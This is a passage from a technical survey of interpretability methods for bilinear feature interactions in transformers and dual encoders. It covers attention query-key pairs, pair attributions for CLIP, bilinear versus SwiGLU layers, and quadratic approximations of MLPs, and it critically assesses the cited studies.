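A head can also use several independent feature pairs. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so no single pair of query and key directions can describe the match.

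Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads respond when the object and the colour fit together, and others when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. A "yellow" feature in the query and a "banana" feature in the key together raise the score in the first group of heads and lower it in the second, and "red" has the opposite effects. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" features in the queries with a "red" one, attention shifted as predicted in both groups and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This comes closer to testing a pair than Liu and Deng's ablations do, because the researchers measured attention to the banana token specifically. However, they changed only the colour features. To show that the effect depends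 on the banana features, they would have to repeat the change with those features removed.

The bias terms matter when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Key features for "correct answer" interact with the query-side bias, so the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Some query features strengthen this tendency when the model has to choose an option.

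In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined a similar prompt about the opposite of "large", in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. Just five attention connections carried 80% of the attribution between the features for "large" and the prediction "small". The paper says this agrees with Kamath and colleagues, but its "opposite" features act mainly through the keys. Both results are case studies, so they don't show how often the method would fail on randomly chosen prompts.

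### Finding a shared property without a dictionary

Lee and colleagues avoid dictionaries by choosing a property in advance and looking for the directions that a head uses to match it. They collect many queries *q* with two kinds of key *k*, one that matches the query in the chosen property and one that doesn't. They average the table of products *qk*ᵀ over each group and subtract:

Δ*C* = E[*qk*ᵀ | match] − E[*qk*ᵀ | no match].

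The attention score *q*·*k* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *qk*ᵀ, so the diagonal of Δ*C* sums to the average amount by which a match raises the unscaled score. A singular value decomposition splits Δ*C* into pairs of query and key directions. A pair adds to that average only if its two directions are similar within the head's query-key space, so a pair with a large singular value doesn't necessarily raise the score.

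The researchers trained single heads on artificial data with two hidden properties. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property when the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head compressed the properties into overlapping directions and the estimates became unreliable. In a test on 51,200 examples, the researchers swapped the parts encoding both properties between the correct key and a randomly chosen one. All of the attention moved to the randomly chosen key's position, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

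They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. In Llama, each of five categories needed only one dimension. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys moved attention from one category to another much more effectively than a random swap, but some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use information that the method missed.

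In another task, the prompt listed nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to identify which box held a given object. The heads matched boxes by both their order and the identity of the object. The order part usually had two or three dimensions, and the identity part nine or ten. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

This is good evidence that the heads use these directions, but the interventions measured only where the heads attended, not whether the model's answer changed. The method also finds only properties that someone has thought to look for. Lee and colleagues do at least show when something is missing, by reporting how much of each score the known properties leave unexplained. But if two properties share directions, the overlap counts towards whichever one they subtract first.

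### What attention moves

A high attention weight matters only if the head then moves useful information. The head multiplies each position's activation vector by another matrix, the value weights, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights. A feature that attracts attention may have little effect on the output, which may instead come from a feature that played no part in attracting attention.

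Kamath and colleagues account for this by computing how much each head contributes to a connection between two features in adjacent layers. The contribution is the product of the two activations, the attention weight, and a weight for how strongly the head's value pathway turns one feature into the other. They use these contributions to decide which heads are worth explaining, then examine the feature pairs that produce those heads' attention scores.

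In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) combine the two parts into rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and scored the input features in two ways. The first score is the interaction weight between a query feature and a key feature, and the second is how much the key feature raises the output feature through the value pathway. If both are high, they write a rule such as "If … then", meaning that the output feature fires at "then" when "If" appears earlier.

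For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each, which reduced 604 million pairs to 10,000. They then ranked these pairs and tested whether the top ones, used as rules, could predict when the output feature fires. They report that around 100 rules describe most features well, although the results are worse in later layers. The test compared the feature's strongest activations with randomly chosen text where it did not fire. They acknowledge that this makes false positives look rarer than they are, because random text seldom resembles the cases where a feature nearly fires.

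Some features also depend on the absence of certain tokens. One output feature fires on "com" at the end of a web address, where the query "com" attends to the key "://". This pair has an interaction weight of 0.079, and the key has a value score of 0.119. If the address contains "twitter", that token has a higher interaction weight of 0.097 but a value score of only −0.007. It adds almost nothing to the feature directly and suppresses it mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who looked only at the interaction weights could easily conclude that "twitter" activates the feature.

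To test such cases in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added between one and four copies of a distracting token to the start of the text. The average activation fell further with each copy. It's unclear how many features have a distractor, because the paper gives the share as more than a fourth in one place, more than a third in another and a majority elsewhere. Other features seem to count occurrences of a token. For example, one fires more strongly when "games" appears several times, which no single pair of positions can explain.

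### Similarity between two inputs

The same algebra applies to models that compare two inputs. A dual encoder turns each input into a vector, its embedding, and scores their similarity with a dot product, *g*(*a*)·*h*(*b*). CLIP, for example, uses one encoder for images and another for captions. If both encoders were linear, with *g*(*a*) = *Ga* and *h*(*b*) = *Hb*, the score would be *a*ᵀ*G*ᵀ*Hb*, which has the same form as an attention score. Real encoders are deep nonlinear networks, so the score is bilinear only in the embeddings, whose entries have no obvious meaning.

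To explain the similarity score in terms of words and image patches, we have to trace it back through both encoders. The *k*th entries of the two embeddings contribute *g*ₖ*h*ₖ to the score. Suppose an attribution method divides *g*ₖ among the parts of the first input and *h*ₖ among the parts of the second. For each pair of parts, one from each input, we multiply their shares for each entry and add the products over all entries to get a pair score. If the shares sum to *g*ₖ and *h*ₖ, the pair scores sum to the similarity score.

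BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes this approach with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output value backwards through the network. A rule for each type of layer divides the value among the layer's inputs.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, instead extend Integrated Gradients to two inputs. A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both inputs, in this case two sentences. For each sentence, the researchers use padding tokens as the baseline, or reference. At each step along the path from the reference to the sentence, they compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast every embedding entry changes with every input entry. Averaging these tables gives an integrated Jacobian for each sentence, *J*ₐ and *J*_b, and the pair score is

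*A*ᵢⱼ = (*a* − *r*ₐ)ᵢ (*J*ₐᵀ*J*_b)ᵢⱼ (*b* − *r*_b)ⱼ,

where *r*ₐ and *r*_b are the references. The product *J*ₐᵀ*J*_b has the same role as *B* in an attention head, but it has to be computed again for each new pair of sentences. Adding up the entries for each token gives a table of word pairs. In one example with a similarity score of 0.82, the model correctly matched "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

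The pair scores sum to

*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*r*ₐ, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *r*_b) + *f*(*r*ₐ, *r*_b),

where *f* is the similarity. This is the mixed second difference for replacing the two inputs with their references. It equals the similarity score only if the last three terms cancel or are zero. Möller and colleagues ensure this by shifting the embeddings so that the references map to zero, replacing cosine similarity with a plain dot product, and fine-tuning the model again. They describe the cost as modest, because the rank correlation with human ratings fell only from 87.6 to 85.9 (out of 100). But both figures use cosine similarity. With the dot product, which is what the pair scores explain, the adjusted model reached 82.6.

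In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) extended the method to models with two different encoders. The method estimates how much each pair of a word and an image patch contributes. They leave the model unchanged and use a black image and padding tokens as references. The pair scores still sum to the mixed second difference, apart from numerical error, but they sum to the similarity score only to the extent that the references are uninformative. They found that CLIP models match objects with the corresponding words and penalise mismatches, though how well the models do this varies widely between kinds of object.

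A short list of pairs can be misleading even when the full list is exact. In the best adjusted sentence model, the largest 5% of pair scores added up to 77% of the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so the sum of the largest ones may be far larger than the total or have the wrong sign. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

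The calculation also needs more steps at layers closer to the original words. At the ninth layer of this model, 50 steps were enough for an average error of 0.005. For the early layers, the error had not stabilized after 2,500 steps. Explaining the score in terms of later activations therefore takes less computation, but by then each token's vector contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a pair labelled "good" and "bad" may describe a match between two whole phrases.

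### Checking pair scores by deletion

Pair scores can have the right total without each one being right, because adding 1 to one score and subtracting 1 from another leaves the sum unchanged. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians to predict where people look as they process language about a scene. Agreement with human gaze suggests that the scores capture something sensible, but people and CLIP could connect the same word and object for different reasons.

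A deletion test removes parts of the input and measures how the similarity score changes. When each part of the input has its own score, we can delete the highest-ranked parts first and see how quickly the similarity falls. Testing pair scores is harder because deleting an image patch removes its pairs with every word in the caption. One option is to choose a word, rank the patches by their pair scores with it, and delete them in that order, measuring how much of the word's own effect on the similarity remains.

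For one patch and one word, we can compare the similarity with neither deleted, with each deleted alone, and with both deleted. Let *a*′ be the image without the patch and *b*′ the caption without the word. The mixed second difference is

*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*′, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *b*′) + *f*(*a*′, *b*′) = (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*a*′))·(*h*(*b*) − *h*(*b*′)).

The right-hand side lets us run this test with little compute. An image with 49 patches and a caption with 10 words have 490 pairs, but we need only 61 embeddings to test them all, one for each deletion and one for each complete input. The result depends on what replaces the deleted part, since a black square or a missing word can change how the encoder encodes the rest.

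Even with a perfect replacement, a correct pair score and a correct deletion test can disagree. Suppose two patches show the same dog, and one entry of the image embedding is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 if the corresponding patch shows a dog. The matching entry of the caption embedding is 1 if the caption contains "dog" and 0 otherwise. Integrated Jacobians divide the similarity of 1 equally, giving ½ to each patch's pair with "dog". Deleting either patch alone doesn't change the similarity, because the other patch keeps the entry at 1, so the mixed second difference is zero for both pairs. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where they intervened on too few heads and the others still passed the name on.

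## Applying the method to models with ordinary layers

Attention scores are bilinear in nearly every language model, but the MLPs usually aren't. Most open models use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses GeGLU, which puts a different activation function in the same place, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). These layers have no exact interaction matrix, so researchers have tried training bilinear models instead, fine-tuning existing models to remove the activation function, and fitting a quadratic function to the unmodified layer.

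A gated layer is closer to a bilinear one than it looks. The activation function in SwiGLU is SiLU, which multiplies a number *s* by its sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1 that grows with *s*. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026), which is about recovering a model's weights by querying it, uses the identity

SiLU(*s*) = *s*/2 + (*s*/2)tanh(*s*/2),

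where tanh ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a hidden unit's two maps give *t* = *w*·*x* and *s* = *v*·*x*. Its output, *t* SiLU(*s*), is then

½*st* + ½*st* tanh(*s*/2).

The first term is half the output of a bilinear unit with the same weights, so it has an exact interaction matrix. The second term is a remainder that changes sign when the whole input does. Near zero the remainder is negligible, because it shrinks with the cube of the input. For strong inputs it is about as large as the first term. If *t* = 1 and *s* = 4, the two terms are 2 and 1.93, and the output is 3.93. If *s* = −4 instead, they are −2 and 1.93, and the output is −0.07. The remainder switches the unit off when *s* is negative, so we can't just delete it and read the first term's matrix.

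### Training bilinear models from the start

The simplest way to get an exact matrix is to train a model that has one. Pearce and colleagues measured how this affects the loss, using six-layer story models like the one in the negation example. Abohwo and Mosen made a similar comparison with four-layer transformers. The table gives the final losses, which are comparable only within a row because the two teams used different models and training set-ups.

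| Comparison | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, equal data | 1.9065 | 1.9021 | 1.9042 |

A gap of 0.016 in loss means a perplexity about 1.6% higher. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. The gap almost disappears at equal training time because the bilinear layer needs less computation per step. Pearce and colleagues note that better-optimised code for the other layers might restore the gap.

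The differences in the last row are too small to mean much, especially as the sample stories from all the models were barely coherent. Abohwo and Mosen found a larger gap in image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the bilinear network's loss was about twice that of SwiGLU (0.143 against 0.073), although both classified 97.8% of the images correctly. On pictures of clothing, the bilinear network's accuracy was lower too (84.6% against 86.8%). Their own activation function, whose eigenvectors resemble those of a bilinear layer, came close to SwiGLU on both datasets, but it doesn't provide the exact matrix that a bilinear layer does.

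The largest of these comparisons is in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026). Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention, and measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. (Bilinear attention multiplies two attention patterns together instead of applying a softmax.) The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The tensor variant needed about 4% more data, though bilinear attention also added about 10% more parameters. With only one run per combination, the 4% difference could easily be noise, and Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

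The tensor variants did much worse in earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small. Riggs suspects the training code, whose settings other people had tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size, and doesn't take the result as a sign that the tensor variants catch up as models grow.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers can replace ordinary ones with little loss of performance. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also describe bilinear transformers as performing comparably to standard ones, but the support they cite is thin: Pearce and colleagues, Riggs, one other recent paper, and Sharkey's note, which contains no experiments. Shazeer's comparison, described at the start, is independent of this group and supports the same conclusion. None of this evidence shows how bilinear layers perform at the scale of the models people use. Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, is 16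 times larger than the ones Riggs trained.

There is also a theoretical objection, raised in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), that a bilinear unit can't fall back on a single input. If one of the two maps has nothing useful to contribute and its weights shrink to zero, a sigmoid gate settles at ½ and the unit still passes on half of the other map's value. A bilinear unit multiplies by zero, so it always outputs zero. Biases would restore the fallback, but Pearce and colleagues' models did well without them, so language models may not need it much. Nobody in this debate has measured whether that holds for larger models, either.

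Even a small penalty matters to a company that spends heavily on training. Riggs doubts that developers would build frontier models from tensor networks if these scaled much worse, say by 50%. In that case, Riggs would aim for smaller models that do one job very reliably, such as driving a car. That may be a good use for tensor networks, but it doesn't help anyone who has to audit a SwiGLU model already in use.

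### Removing the activation function by fine-tuning

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes what it would take to make Llama 3 8B bilinear. Its 32 gated blocks would keep the same number of parameters, but developers would have to pre-train the model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried an approach that takes less compute, starting from a trained model and gradually removing the activation function.

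SiLU is one of the Swish functions, defined as *s* times the sigmoid of β*s*. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, and β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, the activation function in GPT-2. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½, so the function is *s*/2 and the layer is bilinear. (The next matrix can absorb the factor of ½.) Lowering β replaces tanh(*s*/2) in the identity above with tanh(β*s*/2), which shrinks the remainder and leaves the bilinear half unchanged. The table shows the effect on a strong positive and a strong negative input.

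| β | Swish at *s* = 4 | Swish at *s* = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | −1.61 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |

With the original weights, a unit that used to ignore negative values of *s* would now respond to them as strongly as to positive ones. The fine-tuning has to adjust the weights to compensate.

Pearce and colleagues applied the method to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million with β at 0. They also trained a second copy on the same text without changing β, because training on text that differed from TinyLlama's original data would have shifted the loss anyway. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's, which corresponds to roughly 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking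 when they stopped training.

That is a good result for 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of what the original training used. They had one graphics card and tried only one schedule, so a better schedule could well reduce the gap. A larger model might also be harder to convert, but we can't determine that from a single conversion.

The appendix on this experiment reports only the loss, not whether the converted model has the same features as the original or computes its answers in the same way. Two models can predict text about equally well using different computations, and the fine-tuning had to change the behavior of many units. An interaction matrix from the converted model describes that model exactly, but applying the explanation to the original TinyLlama would require evidence that the conversion preserved the relevant computation. For example, we could check whether removing the same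 feature has the same effect in both models.

### Fitting a quadratic approximant

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and find the quadratic function that best matches each layer. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021), an early relative of this approach, replaces each activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero, a polynomial that matches the function's value and derivatives at that point, and combines the results layer by layer. The expansion is accurate near zero but can be far off elsewhere, and it doesn't exist for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The number of terms also grows so quickly that Morala and colleagues propose constraining the network during training to keep the method workable.

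Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead match the layer on average over a whole distribution of inputs. They assume the inputs are Gaussian, with a chosen mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so choosing it adds as few further assumptions about the data as possible.

Finding the best quadratic is then a regression problem. The predictors are all the inputs *x*ᵢ and all the products *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. This requires the covariance of every predictor with the layer's output. Normally one would estimate those covariances from samples. Belrose and Rigg calculate them exactly, using the fact that the value *y* entering an activation function φ is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs and is therefore Gaussian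 too. For the linear terms, a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(*y*), *x*ⱼ) = Cov(*y*, *x*ⱼ) E[φ′(*y*)],

where φ′ is the slope of φ and E means the average. An average over hundreds of inputs has become an average over the single number *y*, which has a known formula for ReLU and GELU.

The products need one more step. We can write each input as *x*ₖ = αₖ + βₖ*y* + εₖ, the part that *y* predicts plus a leftover εₖ that is independent of *y*. Multiplying out gives

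E[φ(*y*)*x*ₖ*x*ₗ] = βₖβₗE[φ(*y*)*y*²] + (αₖβₗ + αₗβₖ)E[φ(*y*)*y*] + (αₖαₗ + Cov(εₖ, εₗ))E[φ(*y*)].

Again, only averages over *y* remain. Belrose and Rigg prove a general version for any number of factors. It also covers gated layers, where the extra factor is the output of the second map.

For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation is about 0.2 + 0.5*x* + 0.2*x*². By Stein's lemma, the coefficient of *x* is the average slope of ReLU, which is 0.5 because the slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line.

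| Input | ReLU | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 2.69 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.69 |

The quadratic fits common inputs well but rare ones poorly. It is badly wrong at −5, but inputs that low occur only about once in 3.5 million draws, so they hardly affect the average error.

For SwiGLU units without biases, the identity from the start of this section splits the output into a bilinear part, which is half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, and a remainder. When the Gaussian has mean zero, *x* and −*x* are equally likely, so the two parts are uncorrelated. The best quadratic approximation keeps the bilinear part exactly and replaces the remainder with its best linear fit. Its interaction matrix is therefore half that of the bilinear layer. For one unit whose two maps give independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance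 1, the approximation explains about 82% of the variance, noticeably less than for ReLU.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to classify handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximant explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They also followed the fit during training. From about step 500 to step 4,000 the linear approximant got steadily worse while the quadratic one hardly changed, which suggests that the network was learning interactions between pairs of pixels at that stage. The main eigenvector for the digit 3 came to look like a 3, then picked up visual artifacts as the network began to overfit. (Their linear approximants also did well in an ablation test, which a later section describes.)

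Belrose and Rigg measured the 95% figure on synthetic images rather than real ones, drawing them from a mixture of ten Gaussians that imitate the ten digits. People find these images hard to tell apart from real ones, so using them may not matter much for digits, but it would matter for data that Gaussians imitate badly.

### Why the cost gets out of hand

Computing the quadratic approximants for the digit network entirely in closed form would have taken too much memory and time, even for small images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and 307,720 distinct products of two inputs. The regression needs the covariance between every pair of products, a table of about 95 billion numbers, which is more than an H100 graphics card can hold. The time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of products, or the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs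 makes solving them 64 times slower.

Llama 3 8B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries. The table for one of its layers would have about 70 trillion numbers, and computing the solution would take about 20,000 times as long as for the digits.

When the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the products are uncorrelated, so each coefficient has its own simple equation. Belrose and Rigg started from this solution and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from their mixture. A linear change of coordinates turns any single Gaussian into this case, so the shortcut also works for correlated inputs, as long as they follow a single Gaussian.

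Activations in language models don't follow a standard Gaussian distribution. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found one output feature in an early layer of GPT-2 with about 100 times the median variance. If activations are sums of a few features that are mostly off, as the sparse autoencoder results suggest, they should also have many more extreme values than a Gaussian. When inputs aren't Gaussian, Belrose and Rigg recommend using their solution as a starting point for gradient descent. They expect the method to be useful for transformers but didn't test it on one.

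### How well quadratics fit language models

Whipp tried something close to this method on all 36 MLPs of three small models: GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU. For each MLP, Whipp computed the best linear fit on real text, then trained a small bilinear layer to predict what the linear fit had missed. The bilinear layer usually added less than 0.01 to the share of variance explained, and never more than 0.13. The gain was unrelated to how much variance the linear fit had missed. In one layer of llama-160m, the linear fit missed 61% of the variance and the bilinear layer recovered 0.4%.

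Whipp reads this as evidence that the missing part is of higher order or more spread out than a simple product of features. The second possibility deserves more weight. The bilinear layer had a rank of only 16, too few products to stand in for those in a llama-160m MLP, which has 3,072 hidden units that each contain a product, according to the identity. In another layer of llama-160m, the bilinear layer raised the variance explained from 40% to 47.5%, almost as much as an ordinary two-layer network with nearly twice as many parameters in total (48.3%). The experiment rules out a short list of products but doesn't show how well an unrestricted quadratic would do, and Whipp acknowledges that a higher rank might recover more.

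Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, allowed more products but fewer inputs. Balogh reduced the activations of GPT-2 small to their 50 main directions and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the nonlinear part of each MLP's output, concentrating on the tokens where that part was largest. In layer 9 the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance on held-out text, and higher degrees did worse. In layer 11 the best result was 26%. Fitting separate polynomials to different groups of tokens didn't help.

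Balogh attributes the poor fits to the layers working like switches, which a low-degree polynomial changes too gradually to follow. In layer 11, seven neurons are on for most tokens, and an eighth fires mainly when they are off. The eighth fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are on and on 94.7% when none are. But GPT-2 Medium and Large didn't show this pattern of a single neuron opposing a group. Balogh suggests that small models may switch sharply because they lack the capacity for anything smoother. If so, polynomials might fit larger models better. The restriction to 50 directions could also have hidden some interactions, although Balogh got similar results with 100.

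The largest gated model in these tests is TinyLlama-1.1B, and Whipp looked at only two of its layers, as a rough check. Linear fits explained 4–7% of the variance, and the rank-16 bilinear layer added at most 0.1%. A more recent study of ordinary MLPs, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), splits the weight matrices into components and estimates how strongly two components interact, partly from how strongly they connect to the same neurons. The result looks like an interaction matrix, and in the first layer many of its large entries involve a few components that interact with everything. But the paper calls the measure crude, and the entries don't measure how much an interaction affects the model's output.

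### Good averages and rare inputs

An approximation can explain most of a layer's variance and still be a poor replacement for it. In the first layer of llama-160m, Whipp's linear fit explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76, from about 41. Adding the bilinear layer improved the variance explained by only 0.002 but cut the perplexity increase from 76 to 43. Those few products therefore mattered much more to the model's predictions than the small gain in variance explained would suggest.

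One reason is that a few directions can dominate the variance. A linear fit to the third layer of GPT-2 explained 99.6% of the total variance because nearly all of it lay along a single direction, which the fit captured. For the median output feature, the fit explained only 16% of the variance.

The approximation can also fail on rare inputs, because least squares minimises an average error. A type of input that turns up once in a thousand tokens gets only about a thousandth of the weight, so the approximation can get it completely wrong with little effect on the average. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) found that for most tokens, GPT-2 and Pythia models predict the next word about as well with a linear map in place of an MLP, and that the nonlinearity matters only for a small fraction of tokens.

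Balogh couldn't list those cases in advance. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, 221 tokens seemed to need the nonlinearity on one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared often enough in other articles, only 47 still needed it, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP, so the need depends on context. A quadratic approximation would capture some of the cases that these linear ones miss, but fitting it by least squares won't necessarily capture the ones we care about.

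Rare cases may matter most to an auditor. The exact matrices of the backdoored digit classifier contained the backdoor, but an approximant fitted to clean images could omit it and still have an excellent measured fit.

### What a matrix taken from an approximation explains

Once we have a quadratic approximation of a layer, everything in the earlier sections applies to it, and the pair scores sum exactly to the approximation's output. The scores explain the real layer only to the extent that the approximation matches it.

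The ReLU unit's approximant, for example, contains the term 0.2*x*² with a positive weight. Someone reading the matrix would wrongly conclude that a strong negative input raises the output. The real unit gives zero for every negative input, and the squared term is there only to bend a straight line into roughly the shape of the ReLU.

The entries also depend on the inputs we assume. If the unit's input has a mean of 3 instead of 0, it rarely reaches the corner, so the best quadratic is almost a straight line. The weight on *x*² drops from 0.2 to about 0.002 for the same unit. A bilinear layer's matrix depends only on its weights, but a large entry in an approximant's matrix may reflect the model, the assumed distribution or both. Two researchers with different samples of text could therefore get different matrices from the same layer.

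The approximant can at least be checked on a single prediction with little compute, by running it and the layer on that input and comparing their values along the output direction. If the values differ by more than the pair's contribution, the matrix isn't good evidence for a claim about that pair. Close agreement is weaker evidence, since several errors may have cancelled. Repeating the comparison with one or both features removed helps, because an approximant that has captured the interaction should change in the same way as the layer.

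## Explanations that span several layers

So far we have explained the output of one layer at a time. In a deep model, that output feeds further layers, so the product of a pair in one layer can become one feature in a pair in the next. Suppose the first of two bilinear layers computes *h*₁ = *x*₁*x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₃*x*₄, and the second multiplies *h*₁ by *h*₂. The result is a product of two hidden features, *h*₁*h*₂, which equals a product of four inputs, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄.

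Each further layer can double the number of factors, so *L* layers produce products of 2ᴸ inputs. Without biases, every term has exactly that many. If each layer also receives a constant 1, that constant can take the place of some inputs, so the output can include products of any order up to 2ᴸ. Such networks predate their use in interpretability. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2013) studied deep networks in which every node computes a quadratic function of its inputs, and trained them one layer at a time, in *An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks*.

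### Why nobody writes out the full tensor

An interaction matrix has two input axes, but the corresponding array for *L* layers has 2ᴸ, so it soon becomes unmanageably large. The table assumes that the layers are stacked without biases or skip connections and are the same size as those in Pearce and colleagues' story model, which have 512 inputs.

| Layers | Inputs per product | Distinct products for one output | Weights in all layers |
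|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 8 | 124 quadrillion | 9.4 million |

The layers' weights already specify every coefficient of the full tensor, and as the last column shows, the number of weights grows only in proportion to the depth. We can therefore store the layers separately and compute a particular coefficient when we need it.

This works because a stack can produce only a tiny fraction of the polynomials of its order. With a single input, a general polynomial of degree 1,024 has 1,025 coefficients, but a chain of ten quadratics has at most 30. *Deep Univariate Polynomial and Conformal Approximation* (2025) describes the polynomials such chains can produce as a "thin" subset. *Learning Functions* (2016) gives an example in which a quadratic expression is squared ten times in a row. A network that follows this structure can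 approximate the result with 39 units, while the standard construction for a network with one hidden layer uses 2,049.

The layered form isn't always unique, since we can change the coordinates between two layers and undo the change in the next layer's weights. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that raise each hidden value to a fixed power. It reports that a deep network's function determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units, if and only if the same is true of every two successive layers.

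### How skip connections mix the orders

With skip connections, let *B*(*x*, *x*) be what the first bilinear layer adds to its input and *C*(*y*, *y*) what the second adds, where *y* = *x* + *B*(*x*, *x*) and both tensors are symmetrised. Multiplying out gives

*x* + *B*(*x*, *x*) + *C*(*x*, *x*) + 2*C*(*x*, *B*(*x*, *x*)) + *C*(*B*(*x*, *x*), *B*(*x*, *x*)).

With a second layer, the output contains single features and products of two, three and four features. A product of three arises when the second layer multiplies a pair from the first layer by an original feature. For example, the first layer might multiply the features for "not" and "bad", and the second might multiply the result by a feature for sarcasm.

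The part that involves exactly two inputs is *B*(*x*, *x*) + *C*(*x*, *x*). For any output direction, its interaction matrix is the sum of the two layers' matrices, and the same holds for a stack of any depth. Reading one layer at a time can therefore mislead. If the first layer adds 3*x*₁*x*₂ along a direction and the second subtracts the same term, both matrices have a large entry for the pair even though it has no net effect at second order.

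Sorting a model's output by order soon becomes impractical as layers are added. Two layers give the five terms above, three give 20, and six give about 359 million, before we split any of them into features. In the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs expects interpreting these models order by order to fail for this reason.

Normalisation needs special treatment too, because dividing a vector by its length is not a polynomial operation. One solution is to divide by a constant, which we can merge into the weights after training.

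### Attention of degree five

Softmax is not a polynomial either, so a fully polynomial transformer needs a different kind of attention. A bilinear attention head computes two scores for each pair of positions, with separate query and key weights, and multiplies them to get the attention weight. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two query-key matrices and *V* turns an activation vector into the information to be moved, the head's output at position *t* is

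Σₛ (*x*ₜᵀ*A*₁*x*ₛ)(*x*ₜᵀ*A*₂*x*ₛ)*Vx*ₛ.

Each term multiplies two features at the querying position by three at position *s*, so its degree is five. Two such layers in sequence reach degree 25, and adding a bilinear MLP after each raises the degree to 100.

Although the order is higher, each attention weight now depends only on the two positions involved. In the "Aunt Sally" example, adding a second name with the same score would leave the weight on "Sally" unchanged. The weights can be negative, however, and needn't sum to 1. Bilinear attention is also less flexible. The rank of its table of attention weights can't exceed the square of the head dimension, as Riggs points out, while a softmax table can have full rank for a text of any length.

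### Simplifying a whole stack at once

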